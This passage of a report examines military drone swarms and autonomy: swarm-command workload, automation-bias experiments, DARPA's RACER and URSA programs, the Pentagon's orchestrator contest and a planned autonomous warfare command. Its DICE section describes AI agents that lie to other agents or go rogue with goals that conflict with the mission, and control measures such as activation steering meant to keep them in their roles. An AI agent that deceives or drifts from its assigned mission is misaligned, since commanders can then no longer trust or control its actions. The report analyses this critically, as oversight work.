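One person could supervise so many machines because the commander ordered tactics, while software chose the robots and steered them. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. The software also hid less important objects from the display. Commander A considered the prepared mission plans "fairly low workload", but launching one caused a lot of anxiety. A mistake could have serious consequences, and the interface offered no real way to change the plan once new information came in.

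The commanders' complaints are good evidence of how much depended on this automation. When real and simulated robots took part in the same shift, the software would assign either kind to a task. In one such shift, commander A had orders to launch only simulated drones and so had to pick them out by hand, knowing that a mistake might endanger the crew in the launch area. Both commanders said that choosing individual robots increased their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything at a higher level. At other times the position data were at least 30 seconds out of date, and commander A described giving orders anyway as "flying blind". Under such conditions, someone who could otherwise supervise 90 robots may be unable to manage ten.

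Besides the people who changed batteries and revived drones, the commander had help from safety spotters, who watched for accidents, and from the experimenter, who relayed radio messages. Another member of the team decided which plans and tactics the commander should issue, such as having the swarm inspect a particular building. Both commanders said that communicating with a teammate added to their work. The "single human" of the title therefore entered all the orders but had help deciding what the swarm should do.

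### Watching robots and judging targets

The study measured how hard it is to keep a swarm moving. The commanders hardly had to judge targets, which is a different task, because the software identified enemies from the printed tags. An icon showed the commander where a hostile person was, but the commander saw nothing that resembled a person. The commander worked on the second floor of a cinder-block building and wore a headset that blocked out everything else.

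The team had tried live video at earlier exercises, but it was not much use outdoors because the pictures were poor, the network could not carry many feeds, and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings the robots had no connection at all. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would increase the commander's workload. They also warn that software that has to recognize real objects would make more mistakes than software that reads tags. The display would then have to show false identifications or the software's confidence, and either might make the commander's job harder. They say the size of this effect "can only be hypothesized".

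So the result doesn't show that one person can approve attacks by a hundred armed robots. A commander could have clicked on a hundred red icons but couldn't have told whether any of them was wrong. To check each target before approving an attack, a commander would need usable pictures and some time with each one. The study has no data on how many targets a person could check this way while also running the swarm.

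The two commanders were unusually experienced. Both had helped develop the system since the program began in 2017, spent three to eight hours a week using the interface, and played video games for about as long. Adams and colleagues argue that the cost and danger of flying an unfinished swarm required using team members. That is reasonable, but a soldier with a few weeks' training might do much worse. The researchers were also studying their own team's swarm, using a method whose development Adams had led. Because the robots acted on tags, no one's life depended on those actions. The researchers report that the commanders completed their missions, but they give no score for how well, and they did not compare the results with a smaller swarm or a different interface under the same conditions.

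### When the swarm changes size

The size of a swarm changes in the field as robots break down, run out of power or join late. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to such changes. Thirty-four people recruited online each watched a series of seven-second clips in which simulated drones of four colours flew across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished. The participant then had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

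In one experiment, 16 participants saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two between clips. In the other, 18 participants saw between 8 and 24 drones, and the number could change by up to 16. The researchers compared ratings for the same number of drones after an increase, a decrease or no change.

When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. When the number rose slightly, they rated their workload the same or lower. Both effects had largely disappeared once the change reached eight drones. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones and rose when it shrank by eight. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change gives people a mental reset. They recommend adding robots gradually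 where possible, and using a large change on purpose to clear the leftover workload.

This advice goes further than the evidence. The effects were modest, and the paper reports averages with error bars but no statistical tests. One hypothesis was that larger jumps would produce larger deviations in workload. The deviations became smaller, yet the paper counts this as support, on the grounds that the jump had overridden the other two effects. Several participants also described big increases as stressful or surprising, so deliberately causing one during a mission sounds like a bad idea.

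The task also differs greatly from a swarm commander's work. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can detect a missing drone, and they expect a real operator to spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems. At Fort Campbell, the commander's work increased when the swarm shrank. After the losses on 16 November, Commander B had fewer active robots to watch but had to find out what had happened to the others and decide how to replace them.

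### Accepting the machine's answer

If software picks out the targets, a person with little time may accept its choices without checking them properly. Psychologists call this automation bias, and operators' trust in the Patriot air defence system is a well-known military example. The term also covers failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A swarm commander who relies on icons is exposed to both errors, the second because an object that the software misses never appears on the display.

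Legal and ethical writers often assume that soldiers will defer to targeting software, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that researchers need to test this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested it by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then usually received a recommendation from an imaginary AI system or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier pictures, which participants could identify correctly if they looked carefully.

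The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, where nobody could make this mistake. When the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates that cadets made the mistake about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and experience with AI.

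Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. They interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it is right. But the figure appears to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it probably overstates the aversion. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate people's distrust of the machine from confidence in their first answer.

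The cadets may have done better because of their training, or because they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task from the start, with 77 percent correct in the practice round against 52 percent for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets, but they were nearly twice as likely to switch when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but a misleading test report could lead even careful officers to misplace their trust.

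Other experiments differ on how readily people defer to machines. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people tell enemies from civilians in a simulation, and found that participants reversed their judgments when a robot disagreed with them at random. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system. They found strong evidence of aversion to the system's advice, especially when an attack would cause a lot of harm to bystanders, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Deference therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task and the stakes.

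The West Point experiment may still understate the danger for a swarm commander. Its participants handled one aircraft at a time, with nothing else to do and a picture to check the advice against. The advice was also wrong about as often as it was right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A commander whose software had been right for weeks would have less reason to look closely at the next icon.

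## Ground robots that drive themselves and identify people

The ground robots at Fort Campbell could not steer accurately enough to get through a doorway, and they recognised enemies by reading printed tags. Two other DARPA programs worked separately on driving and identification, under more realistic conditions. RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which began in 2021 and was nearly over by January 2026, developed software that drives large vehicles across rough country. URSA (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy), which planned field tests until spring 2022, was meant to help troops tell hostile people from bystanders. DARPA has published distances and speeds for RACER, but almost nothing about how often URSA identified people correctly.

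### Driving where there is no road

RACER tests driving rather than weapons. In the experiments DARPA has described, no vehicle had to choose or attack an enemy. According to the program's official page, *RACER*, the minimum goal was software that drives a vehicle off-road as fast as a human driver.

DARPA gave every team the same vehicles, sensors and computers, so that differences in the results would come from the software. Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) took part in the first phase, and Washington and JPL continued into the second. The teams did most of their driving with a modified Polaris buggy, which weighs two tons and is 11 feet long. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the program added a 12-ton, 20-foot tracked vehicle in late 2023, about the size of the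 robotic combat vehicles that the Army was planning. DARPA wanted software that could drive both vehicles, although they steer differently.

*Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Gibson, Alavilli and colleagues, 2024) describes how JPL's software turns sensor readings into a path. Laser range finders (lidar) measure the distance to points around the vehicle, and the software matches each point with what the cameras show there. It collects the points in a three-dimensional map with a resolution of 20 centimetres, then flattens this into an overhead map that records the height of the ground, the obstacles and a penalty for crossing each spot. A planning program tries many possible paths on this map, predicts how the vehicle would move along each one, and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty and little risk of rolling over.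 It plans five seconds ahead, which is 67 metres at 30 miles per hour.

The prediction is difficult because the same turn of the wheel has different effects on wet grass and on a dry trail. Gibson and colleagues therefore used a general-purpose image recognition network to estimate the vehicle's response from the look of the ground under each wheel. A patch of ground can look different from far away, so they trained the software on views from several distances.

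JPL's basic system had trouble seeing far enough ahead to drive at high speed. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) reports that the system took half a second to turn sensor data into a map of passable ground, and a vehicle at 30 miles per hour covers almost seven metres in that time. The map was also unreliable at long range, where the lidar returns few points. *RoadRunner* (2024) tested a learned replacement for the mapping step, which was more accurate beyond 25 metres and cut the average squared error roughly in half. Neither version could detect what lay behind the top of a hill.

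The finished software guesses what lies on ground it cannot see. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) compares it to a driver on a country road who does not brake at every crest, because roads seldom end there. Off-road, where nobody has built a continuous route, there may well be a ditch on the other side. The software therefore also has to detect when its guess is poor and slow down. DARPA has not published how often it does this correctly.

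### What the driving experiments measured

DARPA held eight numbered experiments. The table shows the three with the most detailed figures, which come from DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) and *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023), and from the 2024 release on the second phase.

| Experiment | Date and site | Runs | Total distance | Top speed |
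|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March–April 2022, Fort Irwin, California | More than 40, about 2 miles each | About 80 miles (calculated) | Just under 20 mph |
| 3 | March 2023, Fort Irwin | More than 55, about 4 to 11 miles each | 246 miles | About 25 mph |
| 4 | Late 2023, training areas in Texas | More than 30, on courses of 3 to 10 miles | More than 150 miles | 30 mph |

The vehicles usually drove slower than their top speeds. In the third experiment they averaged 10 miles per hour, covering 246 miles in 24.6 hours. The runs averaged less than four and a half miles, so most must have been near the short end of the stated range. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said the identical vehicles let DARPA compare the software with human drivers, but the agency's reports on these experiments don't include the comparison.

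They also leave out how often people had to intervene. The third experiment was the first with nobody on board, and a safety operator followed in another vehicle. Young said that his teams had reduced "any interaction with the vehicle", and DARPA made a lower intervention rate a goal of the second phase. Without a count, readers can't tell whether a vehicle needed help once a day or once a mile. That rate strongly affects how many vehicles one soldier can supervise. A soldier supervising ten vehicles that each need help every ten minutes would get a call every minute on average.

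The fourth experiment is better evidence than the others that the software can cope with unfamiliar places. The two teams had never worked in those parts of Texas, had no sensor data from the area, and got no practice before the official runs. They could improve their software only on site, during the experiment. DARPA says the vehicles did equally well at night. The heavy vehicle had an easier task, following a route for a little over 30 miles while engineers tested its basic controls and collected data. For the fifth experiment, at Fort Cavazos in Texas, JPL (2024) claimed new speed and distance records for the project but gave no figures.

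### What the Army and companies took over

Soldiers used the vehicles in two exercises near the end of the program. In October 2025, an Army engineer brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, fitted the heavy vehicle with a rocket that pulls a line of explosives across a minefield to clear a lane. A month later, a reconnaissance squadron sent the buggies out as scouts in a mock battle at Fort Irwin. Young said a robot could take over the work of scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. DARPA quotes a sergeant who was pleased with the system, but doesn't report how many vehicles completed their missions or what they found.

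Two companies grew out of the research, Field AI from JPL and Overland AI from the University of Washington. In June 2026, Overland AI won a Marine Corps order for about a dozen vehicles, with delivery in about nine months, according to Military Times' *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (2026). If the contract covers nothing else, each vehicle costs roughly $1.7 million. At that price, an army can't treat them as expendable in the way it can Raytheon's swarm robots, which cost at most $3,900 each.

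The vehicles will first carry supplies for a mobile counter-drone weapon, and the company's chief executive said "we may build on it from there". Overland AI (2026) also reports working with the Marine Corps to put its driving software on ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed missile launcher. According to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*, the Army has chosen Carnegie Robotics, which fitted out RACER's heavy vehicle, to automate its supply trucks, but that doesn't mean the trucks will use RACER's software.

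### From a self-driving vehicle to an armed robot

The simplest way to arm such a vehicle would be to let software drive while a person aims and fires by radio, so the software wouldn't have to identify anyone. The vehicle would need a weapon, a mount that keeps it pointed at the target, a camera for aiming and a reliable radio link.

Attacking by itself would require much more of a vehicle than driving does, so RACER's mileage is no evidence that a vehicle could do it. A self-driving robot can treat a man standing in the grass as an obstacle, but to shoot at the right people it would also have to work out who he is and what he is doing, and keep track of him while both of them move. Someone would have to write rules for choosing between targets and for when the robot may fire. The army would also have to test whether the weapon hits what it aims at, what else it hits, and whether a person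 can stop it in time.

Better driving could still make it more tempting to automate the rest, including the decision to fire. Overland AI advertises its vehicles as an improvement on remote control, which ties one operator to one machine and depends on a working radio link. A supply vehicle that loses contact can finish its trip. If an armed vehicle loses contact, its commanders can have it hold fire until the link returns, or they can authorize it in advance to attack, and the driving software works equally well either way.

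### How URSA was supposed to find hostile people

Soldiers often have little time to judge a stranger. In an example from iHLS's *Tough Dilemma of Urban Warfare*, a van approaches a checkpoint at 55 miles per hour, and the soldiers have 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or children. At that speed, the van is about 370 metres away when the 15 seconds begin. DARPA wanted to start the questioning earlier and farther away, using fixed sensors as well as drones and ground robots that move ahead of a patrol.

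Unlike most surveillance systems, which only watch, URSA's machines would also act on people and measure their reactions, GCN (2018) reported. Philip Root, an Army officer who managed the program, described the process in Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). When a drone spots an unknown person, it flies over and delivers a warning or an instruction such as "turn north". It observes the response and may try again. A human then receives the video, the person's location and a record of their reactions, and helps decide what to do. Root wanted the machines to work by themselves while suspicion was low and to hand over to people as it rose.

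A related DARPA effort called NEED looked for subtler tests. In an example from Route Fifty (2020), a man loitering near a military installation may be studying it or waiting for a bus. A robotic vehicle parks in front of him and blocks his view. If he moves to see the installation again, that is some evidence that he was watching it. DARPA asked applicants to describe ten such encounters, including the expected reactions and how much each might raise tensions. It planned to try them at URSA's test site and compare the results with those of people working unaided or with software that only watched, but it set no target for accuracy.

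Provoking a reaction produces information that a camera could not get, but the reaction can mislead. Someone may ignore a drone because he is deaf or does not understand the language, and a frightened civilian may reasonably run from a military drone. A fighter who knows about the test can calmly turn north. The method would probably work best against people who hadn't encountered it before, and they would soon become rare in a long occupation.

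### Early advice from ethicists and lawyers

Unusually, Root consulted ethicists about URSA before he had any engineering contractors. One adviser, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that raising concerns early can change how the technology develops. Scharre was comfortable with machines that give people facts but less so with machines that make judgments. He said machines were not very good at determining whether someone is a combatant.

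Facts and judgments are difficult to keep apart on a screen. "This man ignored two instructions" is a fact, but if the software turns it into a red symbol on a map, the commander sees a judgment. For the reasons given in the previous section, a busy commander is likely to sometimes accept that judgment without looking further.

A team at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, examined URSA's design from the start. *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020), written by two members of the team, stresses that URSA is not a weapons system. It also derives a design requirement from the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Because the law presumes that an unknown person is a civilian, the software must refer uncertain cases to an operator before doing anything that could cause the person disproportionate harm. The designers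 therefore have to allow time for the operator to look. This conflicts directly with the wish for faster engagements, and engineers can deal with the conflict much more easily at the start of a project than at the end.

DARPA later expanded this kind of review. Crootof (2024) writes in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that the agency was doing more to identify ethical and legal problems from the earliest stage of development. She was a visiting scholar at DARPA, and the agency had paid for Daniels and Williams's research, so these accounts come mostly from participants. They show that advisers were involved, but not how much URSA's design changed as a result.

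### Tests with 150 actors

Kitware, a computer vision company, says three teams took part in the first phase and DARPA kept only Kitware's team, which SoarTech led. The second phase was to run from 2020 to spring 2022, with far more field testing. Kitware's software analysed video from fixed cameras, drones and ground robots. It had to detect people, recognise them again on other cameras, and classify what they were doing.

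Ravenswood Solutions, a testing contractor, provided 150 role players who acted as hostile people or bystanders and reacted to the machines' prompts. The company tracked them in real time and recorded who everyone was and where they were. DARPA should therefore have been able to calculate how many hostile people the system found and how many bystanders it wrongly suspected. Neither the agency nor these contractors seem to have published those figures, or to have said whether troops did better with URSA than without it. Kitware calls the first phase successful without saying what counted as success.

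Even good results would have to be interpreted with some caution. An actor playing an insurgent does what a scenario writer thinks insurgents do, and software can learn to recognise that performance. The actors also knew that no drone would kill them, which presumably affected how they responded to the drones.

### Why a fighter is harder to identify than a tank

Few civilian objects are shaped like a tank, and a tank's shape doesn't change with its crew's intentions. According to the manufacturer SSCI, a drone in an Army test searched an area, recognised a military vehicle by its appearance, and sent the vehicle's picture and location to a supervisor. Software can still mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one or be fooled by a decoy. But when it recognises an enemy tank, a commander usually has most of the information they need.

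Appearance establishes much less about people. Fighters may dress as civilians. Police officers and shopkeepers may carry rifles, and army medics wear uniforms although they are not lawful targets. Whether someone is a fighter often depends on what he is doing and why. A man digging beside a road could be burying a bomb or repairing a pipe, and what distinguishes the two may have happened an hour before the camera arrived. Daniels and Williams pointed out in 2020 that there was too little research on how reliably image recognition handles certain kinds of human behaviour.

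A person's status can also change after the software has identified him correctly. A soldier who was shooting a minute ago may now be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the law of war forbids attacking him in either case. His uniform and face haven't changed, and his rifle may still be next to him. A system that classified him once and then only tracked him would still treat him as a lawful target. To avoid this, it would have to keep checking for raised hands, a white cloth or a body that has stopped moving, through smoke and from bad angles. A fighter lying still to take aim can look much like a wounded one.

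### Flags on 19 fighters and 20 bystanders

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about half of the people it flags. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters. A detector that finds 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else would flag 19 fighters and about 20 other people.

- Fighters flagged: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Bystanders flagged: 980 × 0.02 = 19.6, or about 20
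- Share of flags that are correct: 19 / (19 + 19.6) = 49 percent

The manufacturer could truthfully say that the detector classifies 98 percent of people correctly. But a weapon that fired at everyone it flagged would attack about as many bystanders as fighters, and it would miss one fighter. Bystanders outnumber fighters by 49 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. About 9 percent of the flags would be correct if the district had only two fighters, and 92 percent if it had 200. The same detector could therefore be fairly reliable against an infantry company in an evacuated town and nearly useless in a busy market.

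For reconnaissance, these error rates might be acceptable. A drone could visit the 39 people and give them an instruction, as Root proposed. If this second test confirms 90 percent of the fighters and 10 percent of the bystanders, about 17 fighters and two bystanders remain, a large improvement. However, the calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A lost foreigner may fail the first test because he is wandering about and the second because he does not understand the instruction.

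Scanning the same crowd repeatedly can make matters worse. If the errors were independent from one scan to the next, ten scans would flag about 180 of the 980 bystanders at least once. But the detector would probably flag some of the same people repeatedly, because whatever misled it is still there. Someone watching the screen might mistake the repeated flags for confirmation.

### When the place or the enemy changes

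These calculations also assume that the error rates stay the same in a new place. Discussing RACER in 2026, Young said that retraining a model for unfamiliar ground now takes a day instead of weeks. That is impressive, but the software may still need retraining for new terrain.

Mistakes in identifying people are harder to correct this way. A vehicle that misjudges a distant patch of ground gets a better look as it approaches, and Gibson and colleagues used such later views in their training data. Nobody gets similar confirmation about most of the people a drone watches in a war. If a drone flags a man as a fighter, reviewers may never find out whether he was one, even if a weapon kills him rather than letting him walk away. Daniels and Williams also noted that detailed training data didn't exist for most specific operating environments.

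Unlike a ditch, an enemy can deliberately make the problem worse by changing its appearance. Once fighters learn that the detector flags rifles or men walking in groups, they can hide the rifles and walk alone. Kitware itself warned that image recognition can fail in surprising ways because of biased training data or deliberate tampering with what the camera captures. If such changes raised the rate of false flags in the example from 2 to 6 percent, the detector would flag 59 bystanders along with the 19 fighters. The operator would see 78 symbols on the map instead of 39 and might conclude that more fighters had arrived.

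## From experiments to fielded swarms

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest for software that would let one person command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in plain language. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare. The contest offered up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that turns spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for machines (DIU, 2026).

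Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led DAWG at the time, wanted commanders to state the intended effect, the limits and the timing, without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". OFFSET's swarm commanders did much the same job with a headset or a map. But DIU's announcement of the contest doesn't mention OFFSET, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that the contest grew out of that program.

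The contest offers a shorter route to the field than a DARPA program, which ends with a proof of concept. Companies that fail a round drop out, and DIU promised the successful ones immediate follow-on contracts to supply their software at scale.

### What "launch to termination" covers

DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge*, drawing on Bloomberg reporting, describes a six-month contest in five phases. The early phases involve only software. Later ones add real vehicles and "target-related awareness and sharing", which presumably means that the machines send what they detect to each other and the operator. The contest then moves to "launch to termination".

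The Daily Tribune (2026), also relaying Bloomberg, takes this to mean that the systems carry out missions throughout that span. Neither account defines "termination", which could mean the drone's landing, the end of the mission or the destruction of a target. For an expendable attack drone these are all the same event, and the Pentagon wants the software for large numbers of cheap, "consumable" drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A defence official said at the launch that the software would affect the fleet's "lethality", so the last phase probably includes attacks, at least simulated ones. The phrase could equally describe a system that needs a person's approval before each attack or one that doesn't.

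### Who entered, and what they agreed to build

Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI entered together and, according to DroneDJ, expected to work on the whole project. OpenAI took a narrower role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI partnered with two of the selected companies and that its technology would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions. The technology would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or "targeting authority".

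Google won a place in a Pentagon drone swarm contest but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

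People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should be used only for translation, because language models make errors and invent things. The restriction is sensible, but translation and target selection overlap. If a commander says "stop the trucks by the bridge", the software has to determine which trucks and which bridge, and whether "stop" means block or destroy. Northrop Grumman's software faced a simpler version of this problem when it had to infer which of several threats an operator's drawing referred to. A language model that misinterprets a command could select the wrong target even if it has no authority to choose targets. The software could reduce this risk by showing its interpretation on a map for the commander to confirm, although this would take up some of the time that speech was meant to save.

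In November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the project had advanced. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says that evaluators tested the entries live to see whether they reduced the operator's workload and could combine different vehicles. The department plans to publish the results once the contest ends. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many vehicles one operator handled or how often the software misinterpreted an order.

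### DARPA's plan for swarms without a central planner

DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for research proposals, describes central orchestration, in which one planner directs a whole fleet, as a single point of failure and a bottleneck. If the planner breaks down or an enemy takes it over, the whole fleet suffers. When conditions change, the planner has to receive new information and send out new orders over a network that an enemy may be jamming.

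DICE would attach a piece of software called an adaptor to each AI agent (a program that can plan and act by itself). The adaptors would let the agents divide up a mission among themselves. DARPA gives an auction as one possible method:

1. A person gives the mission to whichever agents are in reach.
2. An agent that can't help passes the mission to its neighbours.
3. An agent that can do part of it bids for that part and announces the rest.
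4. The process continues until what remains is small enough for a single agent.
5. If an agent later fails, the others auction its task again without replanning everything.

DARPA is now pursuing the kind of auction that Northrop Grumman rejected during OFFSET partly to keep more human control. DARPA's *DICE* program page doesn't present the project as a successor to OFFSET.

The adaptor is also meant to keep each agent in its role. If it has access to the model's internals, it could adjust the model's internal activity while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. For commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access, it could edit the agent's memory or the information the agent receives. DARPA wants this to work even when other agents lie or when an agent goes "rogue" by developing goals that conflict with the mission.

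The work will take place entirely in simulation. DARPA told applicants to assume a start in February 2027 and set these targets for the following three years:

| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages per mission | Permitted growth of messages, for *n* agents | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | *n*² | Against a centrally run system |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | *n* log *n* | Teams against each other, with deception and sabotage |
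| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | *n* | Teams against each other, at the largest scale |

The growth limits apply when agents plan or recover from a disruption. If each of 500 agents messages all the others, they send about 250,000 messages. With 100,000 agents, the total would be about 10 billion, far too many for a battlefield network. If messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents, the total would be some multiple of 100,000.

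In DARPA's example, a single drone contains separate agents for navigation, perception and communication, and other agents run factories and supply lines. A simulation with 100,000 agents might therefore include far fewer than 100,000 drones.

DARPA will compare its decentralised groups with a central planner only in the first phase, which has the fewest agents and mostly excludes sabotage. In the later phases the decentralised teams compete only with each other, so DARPA won't make this comparison for large groups under attack, where its case for decentralisation is strongest. The evaluators will create rogue agents by instructing them to misbehave, but an agent that gradually drifts from its mission may be harder to detect.

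Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* connects DICE with another problem, the number of people that uncrewed weapons need. It cites a commentary by retired general David Petraeus and scholar Isaac Flanagan, who put the staff behind each continuous Predator drone patrol at nearly 150. DICE could reduce the number of people who plan and assign tasks, but it would not reduce the number who launch, repair and recharge the machines. At Fort Campbell, those crews were much larger than the team giving orders.

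### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that normally runs operations in one region or of one kind. It is separate from the similarly named body that Donovan announced for US Southern Command that spring. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, these would give it control over people, money and how the military buys equipment, as the Army or Navy has. Hegseth later said the command would become the department's main buyer of autonomous technology.

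A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Owen West, who took leave from running DIU, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In a letter of 19 October they promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. According to MeriTalk, the plan in the letter would let regional commanders choose their own mix of machines, but it gives no start date for operational testing.

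The target for an initial working capability is 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the nearer deadlines from a memo dated 30 November:

- by 4 December, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and its other service-like authorities
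- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander

Congress must pass a law to create a new combatant command, as Vincent points out. The Senate Armed Services Committee had included a similar command in its version of the annual defence policy bill, but the House would also have to agree. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had signalled doubt. Under the November memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. That might give West's team much of the purchasing authority without the formal command, though he can presumably delegate only powers he already has.

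Several critics like the goal of buying drones faster but not the proposed structure. Mark Cancian, a former Marine colonel at CSIS, told Defense One that combatant commands typically operate forces, so one that only buys equipment would need many new powers. He would prefer an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*. He also thinks letting the command take over drone operations would be a very bad idea, because drones have to work closely with the troops around them. Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* quotes analysts who objected that the Senate's version would duplicate existing offices and then lobby for more work and money.

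### The $54 billion request

DAWG's budget for 2026 was $226 million. The administration asked Congress for about $54 billion for 2027, roughly 240 times as much, and Hegseth said the money would help launch the new command. News reports sometimes give the two figures side by side, which makes the increase look more certain than it is, because the 2027 figure is only a request.

The administration put the $54 billion in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority, instead of the regular defence budget. In October, the Daily Beast described the bill's prospects as difficult, and by early December Defense Daily reported that the bill appeared to have hit a dead end. The $54 billion was still a request then, so plans that depended on it had no assured funding.

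The other sums are smaller or unknown. The $100 million for the swarm contest is a ceiling on awards, and the Pentagon hasn't said how much it has paid out. In its *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026), DARPA declined to tell applicants how much funding the project has.

### Who approves an attack

Officials describe the operator's role in these programs warmly but vaguely. Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker" and wanted that person always to understand clearly what the system is doing and why. Strasiser said in November that the orchestrator puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". Their statements leave unclear whether a person must approve each engagement, may approve a group of them, or only has to be able to stop them. A commander could understand that a swarm is attacking, and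 be at the centre of its display, without having approved any of the targets.

The contest's scoring may matter more than these statements. Approving attacks adds to the operator's workload, so software that requires approval for every target will score worse on workload than software that requires one approval for fifty targets. Unless the evaluators also count attacks on the wrong targets, they will reward companies for requiring fewer approvals. The Pentagon's public account of the criteria mentions workload and integration but not targeting errors.

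DARPA is more specific about the human role in DICE, where it wants a group of agents that "operates without continuous human intervention after the initial mission is assigned". It also says that the group will remain under human control, but the controls it asks for keep agents in their roles, within military doctrine and in line with the user's intent. The technical requirements don't call for a person to decide on each engagement. Suppose a commander orders such a group to destroy a command post, and civilians take shelter there an hour later. The agents could attack as ordered unless one of them detects the civilians and treats their arrival as a reason to stop or ask. DICE is confined to simulation, so DARPA doesn't need to settle this now, but an armed force that adopted the software would have to.

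The published plans for Project Agincourt cover buying, testing and staffing, but not who would approve engagements. A command that mainly buys weapons might never make that decision. In that case, the commanders who use the weapons would make it, under the Pentagon's general directive on autonomy, which was under revision in 2026.

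## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, the armed services need permission from senior Pentagon officials for most weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

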